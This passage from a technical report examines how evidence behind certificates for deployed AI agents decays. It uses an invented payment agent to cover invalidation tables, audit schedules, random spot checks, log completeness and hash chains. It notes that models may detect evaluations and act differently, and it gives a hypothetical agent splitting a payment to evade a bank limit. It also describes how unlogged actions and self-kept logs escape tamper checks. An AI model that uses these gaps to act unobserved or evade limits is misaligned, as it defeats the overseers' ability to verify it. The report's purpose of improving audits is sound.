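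Srivastava's alternative is proportional invalidation. Each entry in his register declares which parts of the system the evidence depends on, and whether the dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When something changes, someone classifies the change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. A table then gives the effect on the evidence:

| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
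|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until the test has run again, although it can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved". Whoever authorised the agent must review that decision if it relied on evidence that is now invalid or due for a retest.

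Suppose the payment agent's register has three entries. The first is the test of 3,000 tasks, which depends critically on the model. The second is a drill that measured how quickly the finance department notices a wrong payment. The model is relevant to it, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. The third is a test in which the bank rejected every payment above the limit. The bank enforces this limit whatever the model does, so the dependency is peripheral. A model update would have these effects:

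| Evidence | Minor model update | Major model update |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 test tasks | Retest | Invalid |
| Drill in the finance department | Review | Retest |
| Bank's rejection of large payments | No effect | Review |

If someone had classified the update in cycle 3 as major, the claim of "at most 1 violation per 1,000 tasks" would have become unsupported on the first day of the cycle, before any of the 20 violations. If they had classified it as minor, the claim would have remained in force until the retest deadline. With a deadline at the end of the quarter, the agent could have committed all 20 violations under a valid certificate.

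The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as a "major" change. Srivastava leaves such settings to the organisation that adopts his method, so an operator who wants to avoid a new test could call a change "minor". The provider's version names are a poor guide, since GPT-5's results on delusional conversations reversed while its API name stayed the same. For an agent that moves money, it would be safer to treat every model change as major until a test shows otherwise.

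The register accounts only for declared dependencies. If an entry declares none, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, but this safeguard doesn't cover an entry that declares nine dependencies and omits a tenth. If nobody listed the reasoning setting, for example, an operator could switch reasoning off and the register would show no effect.

Small changes can also add up, and Srivastava acknowledges that his rules do not model this. Under those rules, a patch to the prompt has no effect on evidence for which the prompt is merely relevant, so thirty patches could rewrite the whole prompt without triggering a review. He advises organisations to limit cumulative change. One way is to compare each new version with the version the assessor tested, instead of the previous one, so that the thirtieth patch would count as a major change.

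Nobody has tested whether proportional invalidation works in practice. Srivastava applies it to an invented refund agent, but he chose the agent's dependencies to reproduce a table from his own earlier specification. The example shows that the rules give definite answers, but it cannot show whether real teams would declare their dependencies correctly or whether the evidence that the table treats as still valid would be accurate.

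### Testing an update before adopting it

Both rules take effect once something has changed. An operator that has pinned its model can also test a new version before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a procedure for this. The operator writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its application. It then groups test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the contract and holds the update back if any group falls short.

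Separate scores matter because an average can hide a dangerous failure. Chishti and colleagues cite work by Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) on "negative flips", cases that an old model handled correctly and a better new model gets wrong. For example, a new model might read handwritten invoices much more accurately but be more likely to obey instructions hidden in an attachment. If the payment agent's test had a single score, this model could pass and score better than its predecessor.

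Chishti and colleagues tried the procedure by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 programming prompts, each run three to five times. Code for passwords and databases stayed fairly stable from model to model, while tasks that required a strict output format often broke. In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure. They may be right, but they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain it too.

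The trial was much too small to support a certificate. Even if a model gave 125 answers without a failure, five for each prompt, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 2.4%. That bound also assumes independent runs, and repeated runs of one prompt are not independent. Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition and leave open how many runs are enough and how to keep the cost manageable.

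A gate also requires that the operator be able to hold back an update. If the provider replaces the model behind an alias, the operator learns of any problem only after the new model is already in use. The operator can then change the prompt or switch to a fallback model, but cannot refuse the update.

### Changes and expiry under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses a single threshold instead of a graded table. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

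This definition makes it hard to know when a new assessment is due. An unplanned model update counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, and the provider often can't find out whether it does without repeating much of the assessment. A provider that doesn't check has no evidence of such a modification.

Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the initial assessment. The words "foreseen or planned" in the definition of a substantial modification have a similar effect for other systems. A provider might state from the start that it will move to newer versions of the same model, and specify the test that each version has to pass. The plan would have to be specific, because an assessor could not assess a general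 permission to replace the model.

Certificates under the Act also expire. The European Commission's *Article 44* page gives a maximum of five years for AI systems covered by Annex I (products such as machinery and medical devices) and four years for those covered by Annex III (sensitive uses such as biometrics and recruitment). The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, based on a re-assessment. These limits apply to certificates from notified bodies, which most providers of Annex III systems never receive because they assess their own systems.

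The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. A payment agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not be high-risk, since Annex III covers assessing people's creditworthiness but not paying bills. Its operator would have to get rules on modification and expiry from a contract or a private scheme.

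Four or five years is a very long time for an AI agent. The maximum makes more sense as a backstop to the rule on substantial modification, but it offers little protection if nobody notices the modification.

### Reviews by date and by event

Some changes are never recorded in a register because nobody decided to make them. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which Anthropic described three bugs that had degraded its models, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. No release note would have alerted an operator to these bugs. A re-evaluation schedule therefore needs fixed dates as well as triggers, which are events that start an evaluation early.

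Srivastava separates four activities. A calendar review checks whether evidence and authorisation are still current. Continuous monitoring shows whether a measured value has crossed a threshold, but not that the safeguards work. To check that they do, testers deliberately cause a failure in scheduled challenges and see whether the safeguards and monitors respond. An event such as a changed component, an incident or an expansion of the agent's authority triggers a reassessment of the evidence it may have affected.

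How often these happen depends on a monitoring tier. Srivastava bases the tier on how severe the consequences could be, how many cases are exposed to them, how well the safeguards have performed in tests, whether the evidence is current, and whether anyone would detect a failure before it causes harm.

| Tier | Automated check | Human review | Retest of safeguards | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
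| 1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
| 2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| 3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| 4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

Suppose the payment agent's possible consequences fall into the second-highest of Srivastava's four classes, because money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back. With proven safeguards, fast detection and current evidence, the agent belongs in tier 2 and can run for up to 180 days. A major model update invalidates the 3,000-task test and leaves the claim it supported unresolved. This moves the agent to tier 1, where the longest authorisation is 90 days. An authorisation also cannot outlast the evidence behind it, so if the test of the bank's limit expires in 60 days, the agent can run for only 60 days.

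Srivastava calls these figures illustrative, and no data support 90 days over 60 or 120. He also covers the common case where an organisation cannot afford every review its tiers require. It should fund the highest tier first, keep part of the budget for random audits and report whatever it left out. It must not move an agent to a lower tier to save money.

The European standards body ETSI (2026) has published a specification, TS 104 008, that aims to automate much of the cycle. It calls the process continuous auditing based conformity assessment. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes how the process works. The provider first gathers the requirements that apply to its system from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. It then converts them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check. After that, the assessment runs in repeated cycles:

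1. A trigger starts the cycle. It may be a date, a model update, a shift in the data or an anomaly in performance.
2. Software collects evidence, such as logs, test results, model parameters and samples of data.
3. An assessment engine compares the evidence with the thresholds and links each finding to a requirement.
4. The system's conformity status changes to match the findings, and a report records the new status with its evidence.
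5. If someone corrects a fault, the next cycle measures whether the correction worked.

For the payment agent, the requirement might be that nobody gets paid without approval. The metric would be the share of tasks with a payment but no matching approval record, and the threshold would be 1 in 1,000. A model update would start a new audit cycle the same day, whereas under a purely quarterly schedule the new model might not be examined for three months.

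ETSI's statement promises to detect non-conformities "in real time", but this can only be true of those that someone has turned into a metric. Software can easily find a payment without an approval record, but it will have much more trouble finding one that a manager approved because the agent's summary of the invoice was misleading. Another concern is that the provider normally chooses the metrics, runs the infrastructure and carries out the cycles, and in the self-assessment version also judges the results. Outside auditors can access the reports and evidence, and certification bodies can use them to keep a certificate current, but both start from measurements that the provider designed.

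In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing the companies that develop the most capable models at a frequency that matches how fast things change. They suggest assessing slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and holding a review whenever there is a training run, release or serious incident. API behaviour, configuration and patterns of use can change at any moment, so they need continuous automated monitoring.

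The same division suits the operator of an agent. The finance department's approval procedure might need a yearly audit, while a new model or tool might need a test when it is added. Software can compare the running configuration with the recorded one every hour using almost no computation, which would catch a changed prompt or spending limit within an hour.

Brundage and colleagues also propose "live certification". Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how customers access the system, along with criteria for what counts as a material change. After such a change, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. They compare this with aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval.

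Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should be before it needs a new certificate, which is the same difficulty Srivastava's register has with the word "major". They want companies to announce changes in advance, but also warn auditors against overreacting. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or, in the case of AIUC, sell certificates for it, so they have a stake in more frequent auditing. That stake might affect their view of how much auditing is worth paying for, but their argument about rates of change doesn't depend on it.

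### Scores that shrink with age

A fixed expiry date treats a certificate as fully valid one day and worthless the next. Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a gradual decline. In this design, an agent takes three adversarial tests, which measure whether it obeys constraints, resists false information and changes its behaviour when it should. The weakest result determines how much money the agent may handle. Any change to the agent's weights or architecture voids the certification. Otherwise, each score R shrinks with the time t since certification:

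effective score = R·e^(−λt)

The decay rate λ sets how fast the score falls. When the effective score drops below the threshold for a spending level, the agent has to pass a new audit to regain that level.

Baxi gives no value for λ, but an assessor can work one out from a desired schedule. Suppose that an agent scores 0.90, that the threshold is 0.80, and that the assessor wants a new audit after 90 days:

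λ = ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 90 ≈ 0.0013 per day

Baxi describes the decline as slow at first and faster later, so that people can trust a recent certificate. The formula does the opposite. Exponential decay removes a constant fraction of what is left, so the score loses most per day at the very start. A curve that matches the description would need a different formula, such as 0.90·e^(−(t/262)²), which also reaches 0.80 on day 90. The two curves lose the following amounts:

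| Formula | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 0.035 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Decay that starts slowly | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.054 |

Over 90 days, exponential decay is almost a straight line, so the error makes little practical difference to an agent that starts at 0.90. It matters more for one that starts just above the threshold. At the same λ, an agent that scores 0.82 would need a new audit after 19 days, while one that scores 0.95 could wait 131 days. This is partly reasonable, because a larger margin can absorb more deterioration. However, a high score on test day does not show that the agent or its surroundings will change more slowly.

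The exponential formula has a reasonable justification, although Baxi doesn't give it. If changes happen at random at an average rate of λ per day, then e^(−λt) is the probability that none has happened by day t. A λ of 0.0013 then means about one important change every two years. The model behind the "deepseek-chat" alias changed about every two months, which would correspond to a λ of roughly 0.017 and lower the score from 0.90 to 0.80 in a week. Not every release affects safety, so the right value is probably between the two. It should come from the particular agent's history, and it should be lower for an agent with a pinned model than for one that uses an alias.

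Age is a crude substitute for knowing what changed. An agent's score falls every day even if nothing about the agent changes. If its operator added a dangerous tool yesterday, the agent would still keep almost all of its score, because Baxi's hash covers only weights and architecture. Decay is most useful for changes that nobody can observe directly, such as new attack methods.

### Random spot checks

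An operator who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. For example, one that keeps reasoning off to save money could switch it on for the week of the test. Baxi therefore adds random audits. At each time step, the probability of an audit is

p = 1 − e^(−μ × time since last audit)

where μ is larger for agents that may handle more money. An agent that fails a spot check immediately drops to the level of spending that its new scores allow.

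Baxi gives no value for μ either. Suppose each time step is a day and μ is 0.001. The probability of an audit is 0.1% on the first day after the last one, 3% on day 30 and 8.6% on day 90. Because there is a new draw every day, the chance of at least one audit passes 50% on day 37 and reaches 98% by day 90. If the assessor draws every hour instead and leaves μ unchanged, it passes 50% within eight days. A value of μ therefore determines how often audits happen only if the scheme also fixes the length of the time step.

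The formula also makes audits least likely just after an audit. With daily steps, the chance of another one within a week is less than 3%, so an operator could switch reasoning off again the next morning with little risk of being caught. A constant chance of about 1.9% per day is better for catching operators who behave well only when someone is looking. The cumulative chance of an audit would still pass 50% on day 37, but the chance in the first week would be about 12%, and the operator would never know of a safe period.

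### How often to test

More frequent tests shorten the time during which a harmful change goes unnoticed. For the payment agent, one can put rough numbers on this. It committed 2 violations per cycle before the jump and 20 in cycle 3, a difference of 18 per quarter. If a harmful change can happen on any day, it will on average happen halfway between two tests. Suppose the certificate's test of 3,000 tasks is repeated on a fixed schedule and always detects the change:

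| Time between tests | Test tasks per year | Average delay | Extra violations during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12,000 | 46 days | 9 |
| 1 month | 36,000 | 15 days | 3 |
| 1 week | 156,000 | 3.5 days | 0.7 |

The agent handles 40,000 real tasks per year, so with weekly tests it would do almost four times as much test work as real work. Weekly tests would prevent about two more violations per harmful change than monthly tests. This might be worthwhile if a single wrong payment could be €10 million, but hardly worthwhile if the bank blocks every payment above €5,000.

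Frequent testing also produces false alarms. In cycles 1 and 2 the agent committed 2 violations per 10,000 tasks, one-fifth of the certified limit. An agent with exactly this rate would commit at least one violation in 45% of 3,000-task tests, and a single violation fails the test because it pushes the upper bound above 1 in 1,000. On a weekly schedule, the agent would fail about 23 times a year despite being within the limit. The operator would soon stop taking failures seriously or look for an easier test.

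A larger test reduces both kinds of error. If the assessor plans from the start to run 4,740 tasks and allow one violation, the acceptable agent passes about three times in four, while an agent with the violation rate of cycle 3 passes less than once in 1,000 attempts. Each test requires 58% more tasks, which is practical if the tests are less frequent.

Baxi suggests another way to save money, which is to run a light screening test first and a full audit only if the test finds something. For the payment agent, 1,500 tasks would have a 95% chance of showing at least one violation at the rate of cycle 3. A clean result would lower the upper bound on the violation rate only to 2 in 1,000, which is too high to renew the certificate, but it would suggest that a large deterioration was unlikely. That is enough evidence for a reworded prompt but not for a new model, which may fail in ways the screening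 tasks do not cover.

Fixed dates are an inefficient way to catch changes the operator makes itself, since it knows about them beforehand. Under a sensible schedule for the payment agent, the operator would pin the model and run the full test before any new version goes live. It would run the screening test for prompt edits, use an hourly comparison to catch unrecorded changes, and rely on spot checks and a 90-day expiry for the rest. If the new model did cause the jump in cycle 3, and the test tasks resembled real invoices, the model would have committed its first violation after about 500 test tasks on average, before it had paid any suppliers.

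## Collecting behavioural data and measuring audit completeness

Once a re-evaluation is due, the assessor needs records of what the agent did. For the payment agent, these can come from its live work, a repeat of the original test, a replay of invoices it has already handled, or test invoices the assessor sends without warning. These sources provide different evidence, and the quality of live records and replays depends on the quality of the agent's logs.

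### Live records, repeats, replays and unannounced checks

Live records are the only direct evidence of how the agent handles real suppliers, money and fraud. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the conditions of real use. However, a tester knows which invoices are fraudulent, whereas a reviewer of live payments has to work it out, perhaps weeks later when a supplier complains. Live records also cover only the situations that came up. If nobody hid instructions in an invoice during the quarter, that quarter's records don't show how the agent would respond to them.

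Averages from live records are easy to collect. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an agent's behaviour over a period such as 30 days with what its developer declared. In their invented example, a trading agent should respond in under 200 milliseconds, but its slowest responses take 220. They treat the mismatch as a warning that could point to a changed model, overloaded hardware or tampering. For the payment agent, an auditor could similarly track the share of invoices it refers to a person. Such a figure can show that something has changed, but not what, and the agent could commit more violations while all its averages stay the same.

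Repeating the original test keeps the tasks constant. This would help to explain cycle 3, when violations jumped from 2 to 20 and either the new model or a different mix of invoices might have caused the increase. If the new model commits violations on 0.2% of tasks like those in the test, the 3,000 test tasks should produce about 6, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400. A repeat with no violations would therefore suggest that the mix of invoices caused the increase. However, the test contains only situations that someone thought of before certification, and an operator who has seen the tasks can tune the agent to pass them.

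A replay combines real tasks with a controlled comparison. The assessor could run the 10,000 invoices from cycle 3 through the old model, in a copy of the system that cannot send money. About 2 violations would suggest that the new model caused the jump, and about 20 would suggest that the invoices did. The replay requires access to the old model, the supplier records as they were at the time, and simulated replies from the bank and the approvers. If the old model sends an approver a question that the new one never sent, nobody knows how the approver would have answered.

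Replays depend heavily on what the logs record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query and the data returned. Nobody can reconstruct the action from such a log, let alone replay it.

For an unannounced check, the assessor might set up a fictitious supplier and send the agent an invoice with a hidden instruction. The operator can't prepare for this, so the check would catch an operator who switches the model's reasoning on only for audits. It also tests the people and software around the agent, including whether the approver notices the invoice and whether the task appears in the log. Repeated checks can therefore measure how complete the log is. If the assessor sends 59 invoices and finds all of them in the log, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks missing from the log is just under 5%.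 Unannounced checks provide much weaker evidence about rare violations, because the assessor can't send many fake invoices without disrupting the business. Someone with authority over the account also has to know about the checks, so that no real money is lost.

Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect an evaluation and may then behave differently than they do in normal use. This is a good reason to make unannounced checks look like ordinary invoices.

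### Four shares behind one word

This report has so far used "audit completeness" to mean the share of the agent's activity with intact, checkable records, but there is no single accepted definition. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, uses the term for whether the records are sufficient to show what happened, why, and under whose authority. Nian and colleagues use several measures instead of a single figure, including the fraction of relevant actions on record and the fraction of required details that survive for each action. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrow financial auditing's distinction between completeness, which means that every event is on record, and occurrence, which means that every recorded event happened.

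An assessor who receives a figure for "completeness" should therefore ask which share it describes. Suppose the payment agent's operator reports the following for a quarter with 10,000 tasks:

| Share | Reported | What the figure can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a log | 100% | Steps missing from each log |
| Steps recorded within a task | 95% | Which steps are missing |
| Records shown to be unaltered | 100% | Actions that nobody recorded |
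| Records reviewed | 2% | Violations in the other 98% |

If each task takes 20 tool calls, a log that is 95% complete contains 19 of them. If the missing call is always the request for approval, nobody can tell from the logs whether any payment was authorised. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if the records lack a detail on which a rule depends, nobody can determine from them whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events they contain.

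Failed attempts are also easy to lose. Suppose the agent tries to pay €9,000, the bank rejects the payment because the limit is €5,000, and the agent sends two payments of €4,500 instead. A log of successful payments would show two ordinary transactions and omit the rejected attempt, which reveals that the agent evaded the limit.

A recorded approval may not be the kind the rule requires. In an invented law-firm case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent may send an email with an attachment only if a person has approved that recipient and that file through a separate authorisation server. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, but the server's log has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the rule.

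The 2% in the last row means that reviewers read the logs of 200 tasks. If they chose the tasks at random and found no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1.5%, fifteen times the certified limit. Even perfect logs do little to support the certificate when reviewers read so few of them. Software can screen the rest, although it misses some violations and flags some harmless actions. Outside reviewers may also be unable to see the logs. Rao and colleagues cite work on companies that cannot legally share logs containing personal data without consent, or whose customer contracts forbid sharing.

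The four shares shouldn't be averaged, because an average doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each check. If 90% of tasks pass each check and the same 10% fail all four, 90% of tasks have complete, verified and reviewed records. If different tasks fail each check, only 60% do. It is better to count the tasks that pass all four.

Calculating any of these shares also requires a trustworthy total. If the agent's own log is the only source for the number of tasks, a task that never entered the log is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. An agent that handles 10,000 invoices and logs 9,000 would then have a measured completeness of 9,000 ÷ 9,000, or 100%. The total has to come from a separate source, such as the mailbox that receives the invoices.

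### Fragmented logs

The payment agent's records may be spread over several organisations. The software that reads invoices might run in one company's cloud and the model in another's, while approvals arrive by email and the bank keeps its own list of payments. Even if each log is complete, the assessor might be unable to combine them. If a supplier sends two invoices for €1,200 and the finance department approves one, the assessor needs a task number that appears in every log to tell which payment the approval covers.

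Rao and colleagues identify fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to monitoring deployed AI in their report NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. The report draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants, and on 87 papers. Participants described difficulties with logging when a system's components run separately. According to the papers, it is also hard to gather such logs in one place, and communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many agents at the same instant. The report covers all of this in one paragraph and doesn't measure how many records go missing. It is good evidence that practitioners run into the problem, but not of how common or serious the problem is.

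*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for joining the logs to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents. Nian and colleagues still expect gaps, because people copy agents' output into emails and reports and lose the details of how it was produced. They tested a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text, so that an auditor with the right key can later tell which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly, but they report agent-level attribution of only 22% to 24% after removing all the agents' identifiers. The method might help to establish which agent wrote a misleading summary of an invoice, but it cannot show whether anyone approved the payment.

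### What a hash chain can and cannot reveal

The share of records "shown to be unaltered" depends on the method used to detect alterations. A common method is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. Changing a single character of a record changes its hash, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the next record.

Suppose record 500 shows a payment of €4,000, and someone later changes this to €400. The hash of record 500 no longer matches the copy in record 501, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting record 500 also causes a mismatch, because record 501 now follows record 499 but still contains the hash of record 500.

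A forger with access to the whole log could repair the chain by recalculating record 501 and everything after it. One defence is to require a secret key to produce valid hashes. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system that works this way. The paper lists a compromised operator who edits old records among the threats the system detects, but it also assumes that the operator who holds the key is trustworthy. The system can therefore catch an intruder or employee without the key, but an operator with the key could rewrite the log undetected.

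For a certificate, the assessor has to check the operator's account, so a better defence against tampering is to send the assessor the log's latest hash at the end of each day. If the operator rewrites last week's records, the new chain will no longer match the hashes that the assessor holds. These hashes also expose an operator who cuts records off the end of the log, which the chain alone would not reveal because it is shorter but still unbroken.

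The Agent Audit Trail, a proposed common log format, combines hash chains with optional digital signatures. It is a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, and has no official status. To protect privacy, the format allows logs to store hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs in place of the originals. An assessor could then confirm that a given invoice is the one the agent processed, but couldn't read or replay the invoice unless the operator had kept a copy.

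None of these measures can reveal an action that nobody logged. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the payment agent makes two approved payments and logs them. In the other, it also makes a third payment, without approval, and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, and every hash, signature and copy held by the assessor is valid in both cases. Any check that uses only this log must therefore give the same result in both, so it can never show that all payments had approval.

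Zhao and colleagues also report an experiment from a preprint by Dai and colleagues (2026), who planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The number is small and the errors were artificial, but the result is consistent with the proof. A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, just as it cannot detect a missing one.

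The remedy is a record written by someone other than the agent or the team that runs it. For payments, the bank already keeps one. The assessor compares the bank's record with the agent's log to find payments that the agent didn't log and logged payments that the bank never made. An extra payment in the bank's record doesn't prove that the agent is at fault. In the law-firm case, the mail server recorded four emails from the agent's account and the agent logged three, but a person may have used the same account to send the fourth. The payment agent should therefore have its own bank login that no employee uses.

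Actions inside the company, such as changing a supplier's address, do not appear in the bank's records. To capture them, the operator can route every tool call through a gate that logs the call before it runs. Nian and colleagues report that a gate of this kind, built by some of the paper's co-authors, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the added delay is a weak reason for keeping incomplete logs. The gate's log counts as an independent record only if a different team controls the gate and the agent cannot bypass it.

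### Cycle 4 of the payment agent

In cycle 4, 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks lack complete logs, and reviewers found 1 violation in the other 9,000. If the 1,000 tasks contain no violations, the true share for the cycle is 0.01%. If every one of them contains a violation, it is 10.01%:

lowest share = (1 + 0) ÷ 10,000 = 0.01%

highest share = (1 + 1,000) ÷ 10,000 = 10.01%

This range holds regardless of why the logs are missing. The certified limit of 0.1%, or 10 violations in 10,000 tasks, lies inside it, so the records cannot show whether the claim held for this cycle. Zhao and colleagues call this result "undecidable". An auditor who reports it should also name the record that would settle the question.

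The worst case is very unlikely. The total would exceed 10 only if the missing tasks contained at least 10 violations, a rate of 1%, which is 90 times the rate in the logged tasks and 5 times the rate in cycle 3. Such a difference would be hard to explain if the logs are missing because a server failed at a random moment. But if the logging software crashes on scans of handwritten invoices, and the agent wrongly pays 1 in 100 of those, the missing tasks would contain about 10 violations.

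To narrow the range, the assessor can reconstruct some of the missing tasks from emails, approvals and bank records. Suppose the assessor draws 299 of them at random and all are clean. By the same formula as for the certification test, this puts the 95% upper bound on the violation rate among the missing tasks at 1%, or about 10 violations. With the violation that reviewers already found, the total could be 11, or 0.11%, which is still above the certified limit. To stay at 10, the missing tasks may contain at most 9 violations, a rate of 0.9%. The number of clean tasks n must then satisfy

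(1 − 0.009)^n ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 332.

This calculation uses the binomial approximation, which treats the missing tasks as an unlimited supply. There are only 1,000, so each clean task also leaves fewer in which a violation could be hiding. The exact calculation for drawing without replacement gives lower limits:

| Clean tasks recovered at random | Upper limit, approximation | Upper limit, exact |
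|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.01% | 10.01% |
| 258 | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| 299 | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 332 | 0.10% | 0.08% |

The approximation is conservative and requires the assessor to reconstruct 74 more tasks. With 299 clean tasks, the agent exceeds the limit under the approximation but meets it under the other method. The assessor should therefore choose the method before reconstructing any tasks, following Zhao and colleagues' advice to agree on the decision rule before examining the records.

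Both methods fail if the recovered tasks are not a random selection. Suppose 100 of the missing tasks involved a malicious PDF that crashed the logging software and left nothing to reconstruct. The operator recovers 332 of the other 900, and all are clean. The formula still gives an upper limit of 0.10%, but the 100 tasks could not have been selected. If all of them contain violations, the true share is at least 1.01%. Even recovering all of the other 900 tasks would not reveal those violations.

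The assessor can guard against this by drawing the sample before anyone knows which tasks are recoverable, and requiring the operator to account for each sampled task. A random draw of 332 would include about 33 of the 100 lost tasks, so the assessor would notice the problem immediately. A strict assessor could count every unrecoverable task in the sample as a violation, in which case even one would raise the required sample from 332 to about 526 by the approximation.

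Sampling may be unnecessary for this claim. Suppose the bank's list shows that the agent made 940 payments in the 1,000 missing tasks, one per task, and that the finance department's system has a matching approval for 935 of them. At most 5 of these payments lacked authorisation, so the total is at most 6 violations, or 0.06%. The auditor doesn't need the agent's lost logs to check this, because two records outside the agent's control cover everything the claim is about. The logs would be needed if the certificate also covered what the agent did with confidential files.

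### A sudden fall in completeness

When audit completeness fell from 100% to 90% in cycle 4, the number of violations found fell from 20 to 1. The agent may not have improved, because the missing tasks could have contained the other 19 violations. Conversely, an operator that starts logging more steps may find more violations even though the agent behaves as before. A violation count should therefore always appear next to the completeness figure for the same cycle.

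The pattern of the missing tasks often helps to explain a sudden fall in completeness. The payment agent handles about 110 tasks a day, so a gap of 1,000 consecutive tasks means an outage of about nine days, perhaps because a storage system failed. If the missing tasks are spread over the quarter but all used the same new tool, someone probably forgot to connect that tool to the log. It would be more worrying if the missing tasks mostly involved large payments or a single supplier. The assessor can check this against the bank's records. If 2% of all payments exceed €4,000 but 30% of those with missing logs do, a random fault is a poor explanation. Somebody may have switched logging off, or the agent may have found a way to act outside the logged path.

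Until there is such evidence, a missing record should lower confidence in the agent without counting as misconduct. In the law-firm case, the firm loses an hour of the authorisation server's log when it moves its data to new storage, and one email from that hour has no recorded approval. Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation would be an error, because the email may have been approved. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a finding about record-keeping. If the payment agent's assessor counted all 1,000 tasks missing because of a broken disk as violations, they would outnumber the 20 real violations in cycle 3 by fifty to one.

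Missing logs still need to have consequences, or an operator could improve its results by losing the records of its worst tasks. The wider range partly prevents this, since the operator can't show that the agent is within the limit until it recovers enough of the missing records. The certificate can also set a minimum for completeness, such as logs for 99% of tasks in every cycle, with the total number of tasks taken from the invoice mailbox. With only 90% logged in cycle 4, the operator would have breached that requirement, whatever happened in the missing tasks.

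## Measuring the anomaly rate and detecting a real change

Reviewers found 2, 2 and 20 violations in the payment agent's first three cycles by reading all 30,000 tasks. Few operators could do this. Most would use a monitor to flag suspicious tasks and then track the anomaly rate. A rise in that rate may mean the agent has changed, but it can also come from a new monitor, different tasks or chance.

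### What to count, and over what period

A rate per tool call is hard to compare with a rate per task, because flags tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a detector for agents that leak information flags 5% of harmless calls. If the flags were independent, about 69% of runs would contain at least one, but only 59% do. Even with this clustering, halting the agent at every flag would interrupt most runs.

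The rate per call also depends on how many calls the agent makes. If a new model takes 40 calls instead of 20 to pay an invoice, and commits as many violations per invoice as before, its rate per call falls by half. The payment agent's certificate sets a limit per task, so its rate should also be per task.

A plain count ignores the size of a wrong payment, and weighting only partly solves this. If a large wrong payment counts ten times as much as a small one, 2 large ones and 20 small ones give the same total, so the total doesn't show which happened. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed AI systems, recommends reporting how often failures occur in each severity class. It puts a price on failures only where that price can be defended, and sets a separate limit for every other class. For the payment agent, this could mean separate rates for wrong payments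 above and below €1,000. The rate for large payments would then be based on very few events.

The length of the window matters for the same reason. In 30 days, the agent handles about 3,300 tasks. At the rate of cycles 1 and 2, it would commit two or more violations in about one month in seven by chance, so two violations in a month are weak evidence of a change. Quarterly figures are steadier but slower to show a change. If the new model had arrived halfway through cycle 3, the quarter would have shown about 11 violations instead of 20. Starting a new window at every known change, such as a model update, avoids mixing the old behaviour with the new.

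### How the rate can move while the agent stays the same

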